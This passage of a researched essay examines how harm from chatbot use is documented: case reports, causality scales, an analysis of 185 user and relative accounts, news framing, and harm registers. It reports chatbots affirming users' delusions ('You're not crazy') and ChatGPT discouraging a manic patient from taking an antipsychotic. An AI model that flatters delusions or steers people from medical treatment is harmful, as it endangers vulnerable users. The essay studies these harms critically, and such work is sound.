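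Morrin and colleagues recommend that researchers collect as little data as possible, remove names, keep identifying details separate and work in secure systems. These precautions suit research on groups but conflict with helping individuals, because nobody can contact a person who can't be identified. A company would have to tell users beforehand whether it will only study their conversations or might also act on them.

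A short symptom questionnaire would be much less intrusive than scanning every message. The user could answer it once a week, keep the scores on her own phone, and choose a friend or doctor to be alerted if her scores rose for several weeks. This would work only if she were well enough to keep answering and had a friend or doctor to choose, and the people who most need monitoring may not meet either condition.

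## Case reports, relatives' accounts and harm registers

If a chatbot user develops delusions and is hospitalized, his doctors and family will probably be the first to describe what happened. Such accounts can show that a particular harm is possible, but not how often chatbots do harm. Psychotherapists learned about one of the worst harms of therapy from accounts like these.

### Recovered memories

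In the 1980s and early 1990s, some therapists, mostly in North America, believed that their patients' problems came from childhood sexual abuse the patients had forgotten. They used hypnosis, guided imagery and repeated suggestion to bring the memories back. Many patients began to remember abuse and broke off contact with their parents. In 1992 a group of accused parents and sympathetic professionals set up the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, and thousands of families contacted it. Some former patients later withdrew their accusations and sued their therapists.

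Accused parents had a motive to deny abuse, and some were presumably guilty, but a few cases were hard to dismiss. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus described a young woman in Missouri who came to remember, with a church counsellor's help, that her father had raped her for years and twice made her pregnant. A medical examination found that she was a virgin and had never been pregnant. One such case shows that a patient can sincerely remember abuse that never happened, but not what share of recovered memories are false.

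A trial could not have settled the matter, because no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment that might implant memories of abuse. In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested a milder suggestion by telling 24 people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. About a quarter came to remember this invented event at least in part. The experiment made the families' explanation more plausible, though it did not show that suggestion could also implant a memory of rape.

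Patients who believed their new memories often defended the therapy, so a questionnaire would have missed the harm. Their relatives noticed it first, and relatives may also be the first to notice delusions.

The psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon, in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, compares current reports about chatbots to the early reports on thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Doctors could recognise its effects from a few cases because the limb defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare. Psychosis is much more common. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 100 million chatbot users would have about 27,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before becoming ill.

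### Judging cause in one person

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient usually consider five things:

1. **Timing:** whether the problem began after the patient started the drug, and soon enough for the drug to be a plausible cause.
2. **Stopping:** whether it cleared up when the patient stopped.
3. **Resuming:** whether it came back when the patient started again.
4. **Other explanations:** whether an illness, another drug or some event could have caused it.
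5. **Mechanism:** whether there is a believable way for the drug to have this effect.

The return of symptoms when a person resumes using a chatbot is usually the most persuasive evidence that the chatbot contributed to them, but only if nothing else changed at the same time. Timing is harder to interpret for chatbots than for most drugs because deterioration can itself lead to heavy use. For example, a person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because she can't sleep.

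*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually well-documented case, giving a clinical account of the patient's illness and reviewing her conversations with the chatbot. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic. After about 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

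The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. During another sleepless night, she became increasingly convinced that she could talk to him. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy," and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

| Criterion | What happened | What else could explain it |
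|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delusions grew during long conversations, soon after she began using GPT-4o | She had hardly slept and was taking a stimulant |
| Stopping | The delusions cleared up during seven days in hospital | Doctors gave her antipsychotics, helped her sleep and stopped the stimulant |
| Resuming | She went back to ChatGPT, and the delusions returned three months later | She had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling |
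| Other explanations | None can be ruled out | Sleep loss, the stimulant, a mood disorder, a tendency to magical thinking |
| Mechanism | The logs show the chatbot encouraging the belief | She had raised the idea herself and asked for "magical realism energy" |

The second episode is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to Ms. A's delusions, even though it looks like a case of symptoms returning when use resumed. By then ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They accept that this supports a coincidental role for chatbots. They conclude from the logs that the chatbot did help the delusions to form in the first episode. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the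 sole cause.

Using a formal scale still requires judgement. The Naranjo scale, which doctors have used for suspected drug reactions since 1981, scores the answers to ten questions. Ms. A's first episode and its return could score 5, the lowest score that counts as "probable": 2 points for timing, 1 for improvement on stopping, 2 for the return when she resumed, 1 for objective confirmation, and minus 1 for other possible causes. The medication and the lost sleep make the points for stopping and resuming unreliable, and without those points the score is 2, or "possible". The lower score seems fairer because, although the chatbot very probably influenced what Ms. A believed, she might have become psychotic that week without it.

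A case can also provide good evidence about one step in an illness that began for other reasons. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. However, the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and when he refused it in the emergency department, he said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

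Even this link isn't certain, since he refused olanzapine again some weeks later, when he had cut back on chatbots. But it is a much more specific claim than "ChatGPT made him psychotic", and others can check it against the transcript and hospital notes. The man also gave the same prompt to another language model, which suggested seeing a doctor. Researchers could do this systematically with donated logs to learn whether a safer reply was possible, though not whether it would have changed what the patient did.

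### 185 accounts from users and relatives

Individual cases reach the medical literature only if a doctor writes them up. The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people harmed by chatbots, collects accounts directly through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026). They started with 237 responses from August 2025 to February 2026 and removed duplicates and those with too little detail. This left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

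Pairs of raters with clinical experience assessed each account. They found delusional beliefs, most often grandiose, in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1 percent). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine accounts mentioned a hospital admission, and four, all second-hand, mentioned a death by suicide.

The raters agreed only moderately about delusions, with a kappa of 0.52. Pairs of raters disagreed on about 29 percent of the accounts, and a third rater settled those disagreements. Raters often can't tell from a short account how firmly someone held a belief, and an unusual belief is not always a delusion. Agreement was lower, at 0.35, on whether the person had developed a mental illness for the first time, so the reported figure of 44.9 percent for this deserves little weight.

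First-hand and second-hand accounts differed greatly on some points and hardly at all on others.

| Described in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Delusional beliefs | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Involuntary admission | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

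The gaps are 53.9 percentage points for isolation and 37.9 for loss of insight. Morrin and colleagues say the gap for loss of insight may arise because people who lose insight do not notice or report what happened to them, or because relatives report more severe and conspicuous cases.

The hospital figures give some reason to doubt the second explanation, that relatives mainly reported the worst cases. If they had, their accounts would probably include many more admissions, but the admission rates are almost the same. Relatives did report more arrests (6.7 against 3.2 percent), and only they can report a death, so their cases may still have been somewhat worse.

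Under-reporting by the people affected fits the gap in insight better. Someone still convinced he has made a great discovery has no reason to visit a website about harm from chatbots. The first-hand accounts therefore come mostly from people who never lost insight or have regained it, and these people are a poor sample of delusional users.

The gap in isolation probably also has a simpler cause, the design of the form for relatives. Relatives were asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, and could also tick isolation as a type of harm. Direct questions can make a large difference to what people report. Relatives were not asked about earlier diagnoses, and few mentioned any (last row of the table).

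The two groups also described different kinds of user. Companionship was a reason for using a chatbot in almost a third of the first-hand accounts, compared with 8 percent of the others, and 12 of the 13 users under 18 were in the first-hand group. To find out what each kind of informant misses, researchers would need to ask both the same questions about the same person.

Most of the 86 accounts that dated the onset of harm placed it between April and September 2025. That period overlaps with OpenAI's sycophantic update, but the form only opened that August, and people tend to report recent events when a form is new. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning that cannot establish prevalence or cause. The project's chief executive co-wrote the paper, but the researchers at King's College London coded and analysed the accounts independently.

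### How news reports assign cause

Most people hear about these cases from the news. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. The articles were in English or French and were published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles they could classify, 45 gave the AI system's behaviour as the main cause, and another eight gave the company or its design choices. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another explanation, such as an earlier illness or a stressful event.

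The journalists' wording was more careful than those figures suggest. They called the link "alleged" in 33 of the 61 articles, used "contributed to" in 14 and used "caused" in only five. But "alleged" protects a newspaper legally and doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 referred to a lawsuit. A family's lawyers write a complaint to show the company was at fault, so a journalist who relies on one may learn little about the person's other troubles. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, and police or medical records in one.

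The review calculates its percentages from articles, so a suicide covered by ten newspapers counts ten times. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles, but this doesn't mean that more than half of the 36 cases were suicides. The figure is even weaker evidence about chatbot users in general, because the news rarely covers people who spend a few bad weeks arguing with a chatbot and then recover.

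### Why a register can't give a rate

The number of reports in a harm register depends on how many people use the product, what share of them are harmed, and what share of those harmed report it. Knowing the number of users doesn't help much in estimating harm without the reporting rate. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users and was named in 126 of the Human Line Project's accounts. If one harmed user in 100 had reported, 12,600 people would have been harmed, but if one in 10,000 had, the total would be 1.26 million.

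Drug regulators face the same problem. In a 2006 review, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir estimated that a typical reporting system misses about 94 percent of adverse drug reactions. Regulators can use prescription figures to estimate how many people took a drug, but even without this number, they can check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it.

Suppose a register holds 200 reports about chatbot A, 60 of which mention delusions, and 800 reports about other chatbots, 80 of which do. The shares are 30 and 10 percent, so the proportional reporting ratio, which is the first share divided by the second, is 3. Regulators often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If chatbot A had more users, or its users were more likely to report every kind of harm, the 60 and the 200 would rise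 in proportion and the ratio would stay the same.

The ratio can still be misleading. After a newspaper links chatbot A to delusions, people may report delusions more readily for that product than for others. Fewer reports of other harms from chatbot A, such as lost sleep, would also raise the ratio. If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, the ratio would be 1 for all of them, so the register would also need reports about other products, such as social media and games. A high ratio is only a reason to do a proper study, preferably one that follows users and non-users through their health records.

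Existing registers fall far short of this. Reiter (2026) notes that governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents and that most people have never heard of the places that collect them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor based on news articles. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025), treats a series of cases as a single incident, and an AI-generated explanation describes the chatbots' role as "indirect but pivotal". Such an entry repeats the press's judgement about cause and can't be used to count the people affected.

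Another early collection, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), mixes cases involving real users with tests, including one in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old. A register would need to record the two separately.

*Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint, proposes a common way to describe such reports. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome "temporally associated with interaction with digital systems". The outcome may be cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric. The proposed scheme classifies each event by the kind of problem, its presumed mechanism, its severity, the user's vulnerabilities and the features of the system.

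The main gain would be consistency, because doctors, relatives and users could describe the same kind of event in the same terms. Emotional dependence and social withdrawal would count alongside psychosis. Such a register could include the widow who left her choir, whose case would probably never reach a newspaper. Unlike the phrase "AI-induced psychosis", the definition also doesn't assume that the chatbot caused the harm. However, it is broad enough to cover almost any bad month a chatbot user has, and the register would not show how many people use chatbots or what share of them file reports. Reports would be much more useful for judging cause if they recorded the exact model and date, the person's sleep and drug use, and what happened after the person stopped using the chatbot.

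### Where people can report harm

Some official channels now accept reports about chatbots, but their coverage is patchy. The closest to a drug-safety system is Britain's Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In January 2026 the MHRA told the public that they could use the scheme to report harm or distress from a regulated digital mental health product. According to its *Digital Mental Health Technology* page, the agency has also edited the Yellow Card website to make this clearer.

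The scheme covers regulated products. A chatbot may count as a medical device if its maker claims that it treats depression, but some products count only as wellbeing or lifestyle products. Makers of general-purpose chatbots usually make no medical claims for them, so the scheme doesn't clearly cover the products named in most of the Human Line Project's accounts.

In the United States, anyone can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that the commission had received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, a few of which described delusions or paranoia. It can act against a company, but it doesn't follow up complaints as medical cases. The American Medical Association has asked Congress to require reporting of adverse events from chatbots, according to MedCity News (2026).

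State rules mostly don't collect reports of harm to users. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, according to the National Law Review. Like OpenAI's counts of worrying conversations, that number could change without any change in harm. In September 2026, New York's attorney general opened a portal for AI workers to report unsafe conduct by their employers, according to *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026).

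China's internet regulator opened a public complaints channel for AI applications in June 2026. The science news site 中国科技网 (China Science and Technology Network, 2026) lists the channel's 14 categories, which include false information, impersonation and violations of minors' rights. Psychological harm is not one of them, although a complaint about such harm to a child might fit the category for minors.

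*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and relatives. People would also have to know about it. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, in *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, explored whether apps and app stores could include a way to report to the Yellow Card scheme. A reporting button inside a chatbot would reach far more people than a regulator's website, and the company could attach the model version and publish how many people had used it that month. Reports would need to go directly to the regulator, since companies have an interest in keeping the number of reports low. Relatives would also need a way to report without access to the user's account, because a person who has lost insight won't report the problem themselves.
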